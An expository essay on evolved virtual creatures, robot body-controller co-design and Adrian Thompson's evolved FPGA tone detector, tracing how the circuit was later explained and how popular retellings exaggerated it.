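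The results resembled those of Sims. Many of the swimmers were snake-like, others pushed against the water with limbs, and some moved like a corkscrew. The similarity makes it unlikely that his creatures depended on some peculiarity of his simulator. However, Taylor and Massey also chose by eye, often looking at a run after a few generations and continuing only if something interesting or unusual seemed to be evolving.

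Taylor and Massey had more trouble scoring creatures than they expected. When they rewarded the distance a swimmer's centre of mass had moved, creatures evolved that gave one push and then drifted to a halt. These beat nearly everything else in early generations, so their descendants took over and the population often got stuck at this local peak. Sims had dealt with this by giving more weight to speed near the end of the test, but that only partly helped Taylor and Massey. Other creatures started folded up and then unfolded in one direction, which shifted their centre of mass without any swimming. Taylor and Massey tried scoring each creature by the part that had moved least.

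The physics engine failed when some creatures moved with forces too great for it to calculate, and their parts appeared to fly off in random directions. Taylor and Massey stopped testing any creature that triggered too many of the engine's warnings. They concluded that whatever the fitness function, there often seems to be a way to score highly without doing what its designers hoped for.

They still describe artificial evolution as a creative machine "not limited by the preconceptions of a human designer's imagination". Their experience supports a narrower claim. The search produced forms they had not thought of, but they had to revise the scoring rule repeatedly and choose which runs to continue. They had hoped to specify a behaviour in general terms and let evolution do the rest, and they say they achieved this only in part.

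### Contests for a cube

Sims's second paper replaced the fixed score with competition. Two creatures started on opposite sides of a cube and had eight simulated seconds to gain control of it. If the first ended at distance d₁ from the cube and the second at d₂, the first one's score was

f₁ = 1 + (d₂ − d₁) / (d₁ + d₂).

If one creature was one unit from the cube and its opponent was three units away, the first scored 1.5 and the opponent scored 0.5. The formula rewarded both getting close to the cube and keeping the other creature away. Touching the cube on its far side earned extra credit. Tall creatures could again win by falling, now onto the cube, so Sims made them start further back and let their bodies slump before the contest.

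Having each of 300 creatures compete against all the others would have taken 44,850 contests per generation. In most runs, Sims instead had them all compete against the best creature of the previous generation or, when he kept two separately breeding species, the best of the other species. He tried several arrangements and chose this one because it gave the most "interesting" results, a judgement he acknowledged was subjective.

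Some populations had a working strategy within 10 or 20 generations, while others took much longer even to reach the cube. Creatures extended an arm towards it, or rolled, crawled or fell forward onto it. Once both species could reach the cube, creatures evolved to counter their opponents by pushing them away, covering the cube, or knocking it aside and following it. The lead changed many times in some runs, but in others one species never found a way to counter the other. Sims then played the best creatures from different runs against one another. The winner used one of its two arms to bat the cube sideways and the other to catch it.

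In the second paper, Sims also took his examples as evidence that "it might be easier to evolve virtual entities exhibiting intelligent behavior" than to design and build them. His results give this limited support, since most of the creatures did much the same thing whatever their opponent did. One crab-like creature walked up to the cube, past it and over its opponent. A few did adapt, and one of these, an arm that used light sensors to follow the cube wherever it went, came close to winning overall. Sims suggested that creatures might become more flexible if they had to face many species instead of one or two.

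### What viewers see in the creatures

Hayles, a literary scholar, noticed that audiences for the film cheered the winners, urged on the losers and laughed at the clumsy ones. Even people who knew they were watching computer programs credited the creatures with goals and motives. She argues that the purposes viewers perceive are partly Sims's, since he chose which behaviour to reward, which creatures to eliminate and which to turn into pictures, so perceiving them is more than a naive mistake. The creatures also act out a familiar story of striving and competition, which in her view makes them seem understandable despite their odd shapes.

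But a creature's controller may be much simpler than the story a viewer tells about it. Hayles describes a creature that appears to register the positions of the cube and its opponent once, at the start, and then ignores them. Someone watching a single contest could easily think it was pursuing a goal. This fits Sims's remark that most of his creatures ignored what their opponents did. A viewer's impression that a creature is purposeful or strange is therefore weak evidence about how it works.

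Ray, who built Tierra, later used a version of Sims's system in which a person picks the parents of each generation by their appeal. In *Aesthetically Evolved Virtual Pets*, he reports that the creatures can be "beautiful or strange" and provoke strong reactions. Taylor and Massey add that Ray deliberately chose some whose parts flew apart and came back together, a kind of simulator failure that Taylor and Massey had tried to exclude. The strangeness of Ray's creatures therefore reflects his taste as well as the search.

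### Searching for bodies and controllers since Sims

Researchers now call this kind of joint search for a robot's body and controller co-design, and it still produces both familiar and unfamiliar forms. *Co-design is powerful and not free* (2025) reviews one search that arrived at "intuitive" bodies resembling finned fish and cheetahs, and another that produced "non-intuitive yet effective" legged robots for particular terrains. *Accelerated co-design of robots through morphological pretraining* (2025) reports simulations of soft robots moving towards a light, in which researchers trained a single controller to drive many different bodies. This controller made the robots hop over rough ground, whereas controllers tailored to individual bodies had made them walk or amble. The researchers caution that they tried only one material, sensor type, actuator type and task.

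Researchers also still evolve simulated creatures that swim. In *Microcosmos*, Tensen, Regan and colleagues (2026) model such creatures as elastic filaments in a thick two-dimensional fluid. Their searches, including one that looks for many different good solutions instead of a single best one, produced a wide range of ways to swim and respond to chemicals.

Searching for body and controller together may also miss good designs. *Evolving Embodied Intelligence* explains that a mutation to the body changes the layout of sensors and muscles, so a controller with a fixed structure may stop working until retrained. A promising body could therefore score badly simply because its controller had not yet adapted to it. In Sims's system, a duplicated limb came with its own circuit, which reduced this problem but did not eliminate it. *Evolutionary Brain-Body Co-Optimization Consistently Fails to Select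 for Morphological Potential* (2025) reports that such searches do not favour the bodies with the most potential. Its experiments used simulated soft robots of at most nine cells. If the result holds for larger bodies, an evolved creature shows one design that works, but the search may have discarded a better body.

### Building the evolved designs

In 1994 Sims suggested limiting the coding scheme to creatures that people could build as real robots. Lipson and Pollack did this in 2000 with crawlers made of bars and linear actuators. According to Taylor and Massey, a 3D printer made the bodies, people snapped the actuators into place, and the robots moved much as they had in simulation, although the measurements differed. Sam Kriegman's group at Northwestern University later built soft robots about the size of a bar of soap. The search had no instruction to imitate animals, but Scientific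 American's *AI Designs Little Robots in 30 Seconds, and They Keep Sprouting Legs* describes how the designs began as bodies that could not move and repeatedly developed legs. The researchers cast the best design in silicone and pumped air into its cavities to make it creep.

The group's newer robots are made of motorised legs, each with its own battery, sensors and processor, which people bolt together. *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs* (2025) describes an automatic design algorithm that uses the legs as building blocks to find new "species" of legged robot. Northwestern University's *Evolved robots are born to run and refuse to die* (2026) claims that the lab made the first evolved robot to walk outdoors, and says the lab's earlier ones could only walk across a table. Reuters' *AI-designed 'metamachines' keep moving after damage* (2026) reports that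 the machines can keep moving outdoors after losing parts.

These robots answer an objection to all of Sims's creatures, that a body might succeed only because of the simulator. They do less to show that the designs are beyond human invention, although Kriegman makes that claim for evolution in general. In Live Science's *AI compressed billions of years of evolution into seconds*, he says that evolution can reveal designs "beyond what humans were previously capable of imagining". Engineers had already designed the leg, the most intricate part, and the algorithm arranged copies of it. To test his claim, someone would have to give the same legs to human designers and compare their robots with the algorithm's.

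## Adrian Thompson's evolved tone detector, 1996

Adrian Thompson tested his candidate circuits on a real chip, where they could use any physical behavior of the silicon, while the creatures that gained energy from errors in Karl Sims's simulator could use only the physics Sims had programmed. After two to three weeks, the search produced a tone detector that uses 32 of the chip's cells, some of which have no wired path to the output. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022), which repeats the experiment on newer hardware, calls Thompson's experiment the most famous in its field.

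### Why Thompson dropped the design rules

Thompson had made the case for the experiment a year earlier, in *Evolving Electronic Robot Controllers that Exploit Hardware Resources* (1995). He argued that a search that scores real hardware should drop the usual design rules wherever they limit what the hardware can usefully do. An evolved circuit might then use effects that designers avoid, such as glitches (brief false pulses), cross-talk (interference between neighbouring wires) and metastability (a storage element hovering between 0 and 1). It might even rely on properties no designer could know about, such as a delay that nobody can observe from outside the chip, or the behaviour of a defective component.

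Dropping the clock matters most in this argument because it lets gates that output only 0 or 1 carry out analogue operations, using time as the continuous quantity. A clocked digital circuit steps between a finite number of states. Without a clock, the exact interval between two signals also affects the circuit's behaviour, and that interval can have any length.

Thompson first tested the idea in a simulation of 100 logic gates, each with its own fixed delay of between 1 and 5 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). The genotype set what each gate did and how the gates were wired. The goal was a steady 1 kHz square wave, a signal that switches between 1 and 0 every half millisecond. The best of the 30 random circuits in the first generation oscillated at about 18 MHz. After 40 generations the best ran at about 4 kHz, some 4,500 times slower, and scores were still rising when Thompson stopped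 the run.

The evolved circuit produced spikes rather than a square wave, and it reached a lower frequency through beating, in which two trains of spikes with slightly different frequencies coincide only now and then. Trains of 1,000,000 and 1,004,000 spikes a second, for example, coincide 4,000 times a second. This happened throughout the network, and when Thompson and colleagues used a program to look for modules in it, they found none. When they gave the gates new random delays, the circuit did no better than a randomly generated one, so it depended on the particular delays it had evolved with. This suggested that circuits evolved on real chips might also depend on the particular delays of their hardware.

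Thompson's next circuit was real hardware that had to steer a two-wheeled robot called Mr Chips, 46 centimetres across, away from the walls of an empty arena. The robot had two fixed sonars, one pointing left and one right, and each gave a pulse that lasted as long as its echo took to return. In a conventional design, timers would turn the pulses into numbers, a central controller would calculate a speed for each wheel, and two further circuits would turn the speeds into pulses for the motors. Thompson fed the sonar pulses straight into a memory chip whose two outputs drove the motors and also returned as inputs. Two sonar signals and two returning signals make 16 possible combinations, and the memory had to give two output bits for each, so it needed only 32 bits. The genotype set those bits, a clock's speed, and whether each signal waited for the clock or passed straight through.

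A population of 30 evolved for 35 generations. The controllers drove the real motors with the wheels off the ground, while a computer simulated the arena and generated the echoes. The best controller then avoided walls well on a real floor. Thompson and colleagues also ran six controls. The three in which every signal had to wait for the clock failed. The three in which no signal waited produced recognisable wall-avoiders, but these performed much worse than those evolved when the genotype determined which signals waited. Six runs are few, but they suggest that the benefit came from the freedom to use the clock selectively, not from removing it.

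Thompson drew the complete state diagram of one such controller, which is fully described by 32 bits and has four states, one for each combination of the two motors being on or off. He could check that the diagram was consistent with the robot's behaviour, but he thought it would have been "very difficult to predict the behaviour from the diagram", because the controller relied on feedback through the room and partly on chance.

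### A slow task for fast cells

The tone detector had one input, a square wave of either 1 kHz or 10 kHz, and one output, which was supposed to settle at 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. Thompson meant the task as a first step towards pattern recognition and signal processing, though he noted that such a circuit could decode data sent as tones over a telephone line.

The task is easy with the usual equipment. An engineer would count clock ticks during each wave, or add a resistor and a capacitor, which together charge and discharge at a known rate. Thompson allowed neither a clock nor any component outside the chip. The circuit had 100 cells, each of which passes a signal on in less than 5 nanoseconds.

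A 10 kHz wave stays high for 50 microseconds (millionths of a second) at a time, and a 1 kHz wave for 500. A signal sent through all 100 cells in a single line would come out within half a microsecond, long before either wave had changed. A simple chain of cells cannot store the input long enough to tell the two waves apart. The cells have to feed their outputs back in loops and produce behaviour thousands of times slower than any one of them. The simulated oscillator had shown that search could find something of this sort, but Thompson reports that many people thought the tone task would be impossible.

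### The chip and its 1,800 bits

The chip was a test version of the XC6216, an FPGA that Xilinx was about to put on sale. Thompson used a 10 by 10 corner of its 64 by 64 grid of cells. The cells outside the corner supplied constant values. He fixed the positions of the input and the output before the experiment.

Each cell connects to its neighbours to the north, east, south and west, and contains a function unit that can compute any logical function of two inputs and some functions of three. Each side of the cell can output either the unit's result or a signal arriving from another side, so a cell can compute a function while passing along its neighbours' signals. The chip also has wires spanning 4, 16 or 64 cells, which the experiment did not use.

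Eighteen bits configure each cell, so the corner takes 1,800. Thompson used these bits directly as the genotype, row by row. The search could load any string without checking it first, because no setting can damage the chip. The chip's internal connections run in one direction only, so a random string cannot, for instance, join two outputs together.

Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) report in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* that Xilinx soon discontinued the XC6200 series and that manufacturers stopped publishing what the configuration bits do. They say this halted experiments like Thompson's until outsiders worked out the configuration format of another company's chips.

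### How the search bred circuits

The genetic algorithm was fairly ordinary and ran on a desktop computer with some home-made electronics. It started with 50 random strings. The program copied the best string unchanged into each new generation and bred the other 49.

The program chose parents by rank, so the best string had, on average, twice as many offspring as the middle one, regardless of its lead in score. Ranking keeps the pressure of selection constant. If the program had chosen in proportion to score, as in Mitchell's roulette wheel, one lucky circuit could have dominated the early generations, and selection would have almost stopped later, when all the scores were close. Two parents had a 0.7 chance of crossover. Mutation then flipped bits at a rate that averaged 2.7 per string, or about one bit in 670, so roughly one offspring in fifteen had no mutations.

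The mutation rate follows a theory by Inman Harvey, Thompson's colleague at Sussex. Selection gathers a population around its best string, and mutation scatters it. If mutation is too rare, the search hardly moves, and if it is too frequent, the population loses what it has found. Thompson and colleagues take an estimate of the limit from the chemists Manfred Eigen and Peter Schuster:

m = ln σ / l

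Here m is the mutation rate per bit, l is the length of the string, and σ is how strongly selection favours the best string over the rest. Multiplying both sides by l gives the number of mutations per string, ln σ. Under ranking, σ is about 2, which gives about 0.7. The practical limit is higher because bits that have no effect can mutate harmlessly and crossover can discard harmful mutations. Thompson settled on 2.7 mutations per string using the theory and some trial and error.

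The theory also accounts for the population's early convergence, which in a textbook genetic algorithm marks the end of useful search. Two random strings of 1,800 bits differ in about 900 places, but the strings in this run had become closely related before the scores began to rise. In *Through the labyrinth evolution finds a way* (1996), Harvey and Thompson show that this converged population went on to travel a long way through the space of genotypes. They suggest that long paths of neutral mutations may have been crucial.

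### The score

Before each test the equipment reset the chip, so that nothing remained of the previous circuit, and loaded the new string. It then played ten tones of half a second each, five of each frequency, in random order and without gaps. An integrator, a device that adds up a voltage over time, took a reading of the output for each tone. The score was

fitness = ⅒ × | k₁ × (sum of the five 1 kHz readings) − k₂ × (sum of the five 10 kHz readings) |

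with k₁ = 1/30730.746 and k₂ = 1/30527.973. A circuit scores well if its average output voltage differs greatly between the two tones. The vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counts, so a circuit could answer high for 1 kHz and low for 10 kHz, or the other way round. Thompson recommends this kind of latitude, since a problem with more acceptable solutions is easier to solve.

The odd-looking constants prevent useless circuits from scoring points. A circuit that simply wires its input to its output should score zero, because both square waves are high half the time and their averages should be equal. But the integrator responded slightly differently to the two frequencies, by about two-thirds of one per cent to judge from the constants. With k₁ and k₂ both set to 1, these circuits earned points for that difference, and the population could not evolve past them. Thompson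 measured the effect and chose the constants to cancel it. The circuits were exploiting a flaw in the measuring equipment, which is part of any test on real hardware.

The integrator also gave credit for slight differences, which Thompson's earlier, unsuccessful scoring had not done. No circuit in the first generation could do any part of the task, so a pass/fail rule would have done little to distinguish them. The integrator could register that a circuit's output dipped slightly more often for one tone than for the other. Thompson observes that finding a suitable way to score candidates can be a considerable task in itself. He did not design the circuit, but he did work out how to score candidates after his first attempt failed.

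Each test took five seconds, and the rest of the run took negligible time. Testing 50 candidates in each of 5,000 generations would take 1,250,000 seconds, or about 14.5 days, which fits the reported two to three weeks. Thompson was busy with another project and says the run took none of his time.

### From copying the input to a clean answer

An oscilloscope connected to the chip's output displayed what the best circuit was doing as the run went on.

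| Generation | Output for 1 kHz | Output for 10 kHz |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Constant 5 volts | Constant 5 volts |
| 220 | A copy of the input, with a fast ripple on the high parts | The same |
| 650 | High, with occasional low pulses | Still roughly a copy of the input |
| 1,100 | Almost perfectly steady at 5 volts | Still roughly a copy of the input |
| 1,400 | Mostly high, with a strange waveform | Mostly low, with a strange waveform |
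| 2,800 | Steady and low | High, with rapid glitches |
| 3,500 | Steady and low, apart from rare spikes | Steady and high, apart from rare spikes |
| 4,100 | Steady at 0 volts | Steady at 5 volts |

The best circuit in the first generation scored slightly above zero because of noise. At generation 220, the output roughly copied the input but had a ripple on it. The ripple was faster than the chip's gates can switch between 0 and 1, so the output was making small oscillations just below the normal high voltage. A perfect copy of the input would have scored zero, so any real advantage this circuit had must have come from the ways its output differed from the input.

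Generation 1,400 looks like a step backwards, because the tidy response to the 1 kHz tone had disappeared. The fitness function may explain why selection favoured the change. A circuit whose output stays high for the 1 kHz tone and copies the 10 kHz tone averages 5 volts for the first and about 2.5 volts for the second, which is half the greatest possible difference. To do better, the circuit had to bring its average for the 10 kHz tone below 2.5 volts, and a circuit that did this could score higher even if its output was less tidy.

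The waveforms remained odd for more than a thousand generations. Thompson writes that those at generation 2,550 "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". Digital design keeps the transistors in a logic gate fully on or fully off, but in the evolving circuits, gates wired into loops could also work with their transistors partly on. Thompson says the chip was no longer a digital system and its gates were "not being used to 'do' logic". The final output looks digital only because circuits scored higher for a large difference between two voltages.

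By generation 2,800 the circuit had also swapped its answers, which didn't affect its score because the formula takes an absolute value. The remaining glitches and spikes took another 1,300 generations to disappear, and the last 900 or so generations brought no visible change. Thompson chose the best circuit of generation 5,000 as the final one. When the tone changed, its output moved cleanly from one level to the other with no delay that he could see.

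### The cells that mattered

Thompson first traced every path of wires and cells in the final circuit that could lead to the output, assuming, to be safe, that every input to a cell could affect it. About half of the cells and wires had no path to the output, and he removed them from the diagram.

He then tested the cells themselves with a program that picked one at random, held the output of its function unit at a constant 0 or 1, and measured the circuit's fitness. If fitness fell, the program released the cell. Otherwise it left the cell fixed. Repeating this built up the largest set of cells that could be fixed at the same time without lowering fitness, which left a working core of 32 cells.

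The two results did not agree, because some of the 32 cells had been eliminated on the grounds that the wiring diagram showed no path from them to the output. Fixing one of these in the top left of the grid introduced stray pulses or a short delay when the tone changed. Two signals that the circuit used passed through another, at the bottom right, but none of its neighbours used the result of its own function. Fixing that result still badly damaged the circuit's performance. Thompson concluded that such cells must influence their immediate neighbours by some route other than the normal wires. He suggested the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, but did not establish which.

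The figure of 32 involves some judgement. Several cells in the top-left corner had effects too small for the program to detect individually, but together they made a noticeable difference. Thompson tested these by hand, watching the oscilloscope for several minutes after each change in case a rare spike appeared.

The core may be small because compactness helped lineages survive mutation, even though the fitness score did not reward compactness. Thompson points out that genetic algorithms like this one can favour circuits that most mutations leave unharmed. A circuit that uses few cells has this property, because mutations to the other cells do nothing.

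### How far outside practice the circuit was

The circuit is far from normal digital design. It has no clock and no modules, its loops run in all directions, and it depends on effects that designers try to suppress. Thompson says the absence of modules is unsurprising, since nothing in the coding scheme favoured them. His 1995 paper had listed cross-talk among the effects that evolution might use, so the cells without a path to the output surprised him less than they might have surprised most engineers, though he could not have predicted which cells they would be.

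Thompson did not present the principle as new, either. He cites Grey Walter's tortoises, Carver Mead's analogue chips, and "pulse-stream" neural networks, which use the timing of pulses to do analogue work on digital hardware. Engineers had therefore already broken the usual rules on purpose, but they relied on effects that they knew about and chose. The search needed no such knowledge, and it could use a coupling between cells that Thompson himself could not identify afterwards.

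Thompson's tentative claim that the circuit takes up less silicon than a person's design would has weaker support. His paper doesn't compare it with any human design for the same 100 cells. The problem was also hard because clocks and outside parts were banned, and engineers rarely face that ban, so they have had little reason to look for good solutions under it. A product that had to tell two tones apart would normally have a clock available.

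### Temperature and position

A circuit that times a wave by the natural behaviour of its components should be sensitive to anything that changes that behaviour. Thompson tested this by feeding the circuit frequencies from 0.625 to 31.25 kHz at three temperatures. At 31.2 °C, measured on the chip's case, the output stayed at 5 volts for all frequencies above 4.5 kHz and at 0 volts for all those below 1.6 kHz. In between, it pulsed, spending more time at 0 volts as the frequency fell. The circuit therefore had a wide margin on both sides of the two tones it had evolved with, although no other tone had counted towards its score.

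Thompson warmed the chip by putting a 60-watt light bulb next to it and cooled it by opening all the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. Changing the temperature shifted the whole response curve towards higher or lower frequencies.

| Case temperature | 10 kHz tone | 1 kHz tone |
|---|---|---|
| 23.5 °C | Steady 5 volts | 0 volts, with brief pulses to 5 |
| 31.2 °C | Steady 5 volts | Steady 0 volts |
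| 43.0 °C | 5 volts, with brief pulses to 0 | Steady 0 volts |

The chip's temperature had varied by about 5 °C either way during the run, and the circuit worked perfectly over that 10 °C range. The errors were small just outside that range and grew further from it. Thompson thought it unreasonable to expect more of a circuit that had never encountered other conditions.

Thompson then loaded the final population into a different 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The cells there are nominally identical, but their delays and capacitances differ slightly. The circuit that had been best in the original region lost about 7 per cent of its fitness, but another came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score. Thompson let the run continue there, and within 100 generations, about seven hours of testing, the population had recovered perfect performance. When he moved this new population back to the original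 region, its best circuit did worse, but another one worked perfectly.

Similarly, when Thompson and colleagues had earlier introduced a permanent fault into the robot controller's memory, no member of the population did as well as the previous best, but further evolution restored both the average and the best scores. In each case the population was more adaptable than any single circuit in it, because its members differed slightly and the search could restart from whichever ones suited the new conditions.

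A manufacturer, however, needs one design that works in every copy of a product. A circuit that depended on one region of one chip might fail on another chip of the same type, and the two earlier papers had already proposed remedies, such as scoring each candidate on several chips or in several positions. After the tone experiment, Thompson planned to score every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and supply voltages. This would take no longer, since the chips could work in parallel, and he saw good reason to think that evolution could find general solutions more easily than specialised ones. He cautioned that success was not certain, because no set of tests could include every combination of conditions a circuit might meet.

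## How the tone detector worked, and what retellings changed

A year after the experiment, Thompson said of his circuit, "I don't have the faintest idea how it works" (Davidson 1997, *Creatures from primordial silicon*, New Scientist). He suspected that the feedback loops made delayed copies of the input, which then interfered with the original. He could not check this directly because he needed to measure analogue voltages inside the cells, and the chip gave only digital access to them. In 1999 he and a colleague, Paul Layzell, published an analysis that explained most of the circuit and traced the rest to one unidentified effect in the silicon.

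### Three parts and a reset

When Thompson and Layzell gradually raised the input from 1 to 10 kHz, the output switched rapidly between its two levels and spent more and more time at 5 volts. This on-off behaviour suggested that ordinary logic might describe part of the circuit. They assumed for the moment that every cell worked as a normal logic gate, and redrew the configuration as a logic diagram with three parts, A, B and C.

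Parts A and B contain feedback loops of a kind that digital designers allow only under the control of a clock or something similar. But in many of the gates in these parts, a single input can decide the output. An AND gate, for example, outputs 0 if either input is 0. When the circuit's input goes high, a cascade of such gates breaks every loop in A and B. All their gates settle within 20 nanoseconds and stay fixed until the input goes low again. So for half of every wave, these parts follow digital design rules, even though the search did not require it.

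Part C is built around a multiplexer, a switch that passes on one of its two inputs. While B is fixed, the multiplexer passes on its own output, which returns to it unchanged about 9 nanoseconds later. This loop supplies the output of the whole circuit, and most of the time it acts as a memory of the last answer.

The output changes only when the input falls, so Thompson and Layzell tried single pulses, which the circuit had never received during evolution. A short pulse sent the output to 5 volts, further short pulses left it there, and one long pulse sent it back to 0. Each time, the output reached the right level within 200 nanoseconds of the end of the pulse. The gaps between pulses could be any length as long as the input was low for at least 200 nanoseconds before and after each pulse, so the circuit times only the high half of each wave.

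Parts A and B are fixed after 20 nanoseconds and part C holds its old value, so nothing in the logic diagram changes from then until the pulse ends. Even the shorter pulse lasts 50 microseconds, 2,500 times as long as A and B take to settle. Yet the output afterwards depends on how long the pulse lasted, and it is hard to see what could be timing it.

### Looking for activity during the pulse

Thompson and Layzell found this hard to believe, so they checked it. This type of chip uses power mainly when its voltages change, and its power consumption fell to the idle level during the pulse. They also routed internal signals, one at a time, to an outside pin. Sometimes this altered the circuit's behaviour or stopped it working, but they observed at least one signal from every loop while the circuit was still telling the pulses apart. None of these signals showed any activity during a pulse. To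 check for very brief glitches circulating unseen, they designed a glitch detector using two spare cells, and it detected none.

They then tried to reproduce the circuit in a computer simulation, varying the time delays and stray capacitances over a wide range, and in a version built from separate multiplexer chips, with delays in the same proportions. Neither ever distinguished the tones, but the simulation did confirm that the circuit falls quiet within a few tens of nanoseconds of the input going high.

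Thompson and Layzell also traced the circuit's ancestors back to the first one that responded to frequency. Its output stayed low during a pulse and then oscillated at one of two frequencies, depending on how long the pulse had been. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the lower frequency. The two circuits had identical logic diagrams and differed only in details such as where a cell took an input that its function ignored. The later circuit's response to pulse length therefore depended on a physical difference that the logic diagrams did not show.

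Thompson and Layzell saw similar pairs of oscillations inside part A of the final circuit. When the input falls, it releases the loops, and how part A starts oscillating depends on the length of the pulse. Parts B and C use this difference during roughly the first 100 nanoseconds to settle on a steady output. The two researchers understood this stage well enough to simulate it.

The simulation also accounted for the influence of the cells that had no wired path to the output. The delays on the connections from A to B and C were crucial, and all the unconnected cells lie on or beside those connections. Changing the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the cells on the chip. The cells fine-tune the timing of sensitive signals but don't give the circuit its ability to measure a pulse.

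The remaining question is how the length of a pulse affects the state in which part A starts. Thompson and Layzell ruled out circulating glitches, beating between oscillations, metastability and the slow warming of the chip by its own current. They guessed, but said they could not be sure, that some unknown parasitic capacitance (an unintended ability of part of the chip to store charge) slowly charges or discharges during the pulse.

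If the guess is right, the circuit works on the same principle as the resistor and capacitor that Thompson had ruled out, and the search found a capacitor that nobody had meant to put on the chip. An engineer could easily have thought of the method, but would have had no way to know that this capacitor existed or how to connect to it.

### What a partial explanation was good for

Some simple systems with feedback run normally for a long time and then abruptly change their behaviour, and five-second tests would almost never catch this. Thompson and Layzell considered such long-term failures highly unlikely in the tone detector because the input forces it into the same stable logic state in every cycle. They could conclude this without identifying the timing effect.

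Two years earlier, Davidson had reported a disagreement about whether anyone should use circuits that nobody understands. Inman Harvey, Thompson's colleague, asked who would guarantee such a part in a safety-critical system, and who could be sued if it failed. Pierre Marchal, of the Swiss Centre for Electronics and Microtechnology, replied that nobody tests every possibility inside an ordinary microprocessor either. Both thought safety would have to rest on exhaustive testing. The 1999 analysis suggests a better option, since knowing about the reset gives some assurance about untested conditions.

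### How the story changed

Popular accounts mostly repeat what people knew in 1997. Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007) says of the circuit that "no one had the foggiest notion how it worked", eight years after Thompson and Layzell explained most of it. Lehman and colleagues' passage on the circuit also omits the later analysis.

Retellings also changed the number of cells. Thompson reported a working core of 32 cells, including the ones with no path to the output. Davidson wrote that 32 cells were essential and that "a further five" had no route to the output but still mattered. Damn Interesting's 2007 article gives the total as 37, probably by adding those two numbers. On the forum Hacker News, rkagerer later repeated the figure, describing the circuit as "reducible to a mere 37 logic gates" and linking to both that article and Thompson's paper.

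Retellings also made stronger claims about how small the circuit was. Thompson had claimed only tentatively that it saved silicon. Davidson said it had fewer than a tenth of the components a human designer would have used, and rkagerer called it more compact than anything a human engineer would ever come up with. Neither offers a human design for comparison, so their claims rest on no more evidence than Thompson's.

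Retellings changed the description of the unconnected cells most. In Thompson's tests, fixing one of these cells at a constant value caused slight to severe damage, depending on the cell. Davidson says the circuit stopped working if Thompson disconnected the five cells, and Damn Interesting says that disabling any one of them destroyed the circuit's ability to tell the tones apart. These popular versions make every unconnected cell sound essential, but the slight effects fit the later finding that the cells tune delays.

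Thompson had offered electromagnetic coupling only as a possible explanation. Damn Interesting calls magnetic fields "most likely", and Lehman and colleagues say that evolution had learned to use electromagnetic coupling. They add that a human designer would not have considered it, but Thompson had allowed for interference between wires before he ran the experiment. Lehman and colleagues also say that Thompson disabled everything outside the "main powered circuit", but all the cells had power, and some lacked a wired path to the output.

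Some smaller errors make the search look more like a person learning. Damn Interesting says that by generation 1,400 the chip had a success rate above 50 per cent, but the fitness function measured a difference between average voltages, not the number of correct answers. Other additions may be true but are harder to trace. Davidson opens with Thompson saying "go" and "stop" into a microphone and the circuit telling the words apart after further evolution, but Thompson's paper on the tone detector covers only tones. Damn Interesting repeats the story and adds that the extra training took a few hundred generations, a number Davidson does not give.

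### Other chips and other temperatures

Outside the lab's temperature range, the circuit still separated high tones from low ones, but the boundary between them shifted. Thompson and Layzell contrast this with digital circuits, which usually behave the same at every temperature until they near their limits, then fail suddenly. Lehman and colleagues, however, write that the circuit "had evolved to work only in the specific temperature conditions in the lab".

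The claim that the circuit worked on only one chip also overstates what Thompson and Layzell reported. They wrote that its performance got worse on a different chip of the same type, as it had in another region of the original chip, but they did not say that it stopped working. Damn Interesting is fairly accurate in saying that the circuit did not work reliably on other chips.

The difference matters little to a manufacturer, who needs one design that works on every chip. Davidson points out that conventional microprocessors typically work from −20 to 80 °C, and that a circuit needing its own temperature controller would no longer be cheap or low-power. When Davidson wrote, Thompson planned to score each circuit on five chips. If he couldn't evolve circuits that tolerated temperature changes, he would add a clock to the available components and let the search find a use for it.

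Thompson pursued the problem in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (1998) and, with Layzell, in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (2000). Whitley and colleagues describe the apparatus, which Thompson called the Evolvatron. It exposed candidate circuits to a controlled set of conditions during evolution.

It is unclear how many conditions this approach needs. In the discussion under rkagerer's comment, one reader suggests that running the search on several chips would have solved the problem. Others reply that chips bought together may come from the same silicon wafer, that components age, and that a later version of the chip may lack the effect altogether. On this view, a design is safe only if it relies on nothing beyond the manufacturer's published specification. Another suggestion is to evolve circuits in a simulator that randomly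 varies each component within its production tolerances. That would give up the access to real physics that led Thompson to work on a chip.

Engineers can also tune each copy separately, so no single design has to suit them all. Whitley and colleagues cite work by Takahashi and others in which a genetic algorithm adjusted clock timing on chips after manufacture, correcting for signals that arrived out of step. Here the engineer wants a solution that suits only one chip, but has to run a search for every chip sold.

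### Repeating the experiment on newer chips

Whitley and colleagues returned to intrinsic evolution using a block of 96 cells on the Lattice iCE40, a cheap modern FPGA. Each cell takes 864 configuration bits, compared with 18 on Thompson's chip, and loading a circuit took about 3.5 seconds. To make the search manageable, they barred long wires, let each cell take signals from at most two neighbours, and limited it to one logic function. Their search therefore had less freedom than Thompson's, although the chip was more complicated.

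They first measured how much nominally identical chips differ by loading the same hand-designed oscillator, a ring of cells with no clock, onto four of them. It ran at 9.365 MHz on the slowest chip and 9.912 MHz on the fastest, a difference of almost 6 per cent. An unclocked circuit can therefore behave differently from chip to chip even when a person designed it.

Next they evolved an oscillator to produce a set frequency, as Thompson had done in his simulation. The best circuit reached the highest score after about 75 generations, but its frequency wandered by as much as 100 Hz either side of the target. When they loaded it onto three other chips of the same model, it produced nothing on two of them and a signal of about 30 kHz on the third. Heating the original chip to 62 °C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude before the output stopped. In a refrigerator at 7 °C, the circuit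 produced no output for several minutes, until it had warmed up. Both times, normal behaviour returned at ordinary temperatures.

The popular description of Thompson's detector, a circuit that works only on one chip at one temperature, fits this oscillator much better than it fits the detector. However, the oscillator was unstable even on its own chip, and the researchers evolved it for only 100 generations. They suspect it was unstable because the one-second test was too short to enforce a steady rhythm, or because the score rose so steeply near the target that most of the population received almost nothing.

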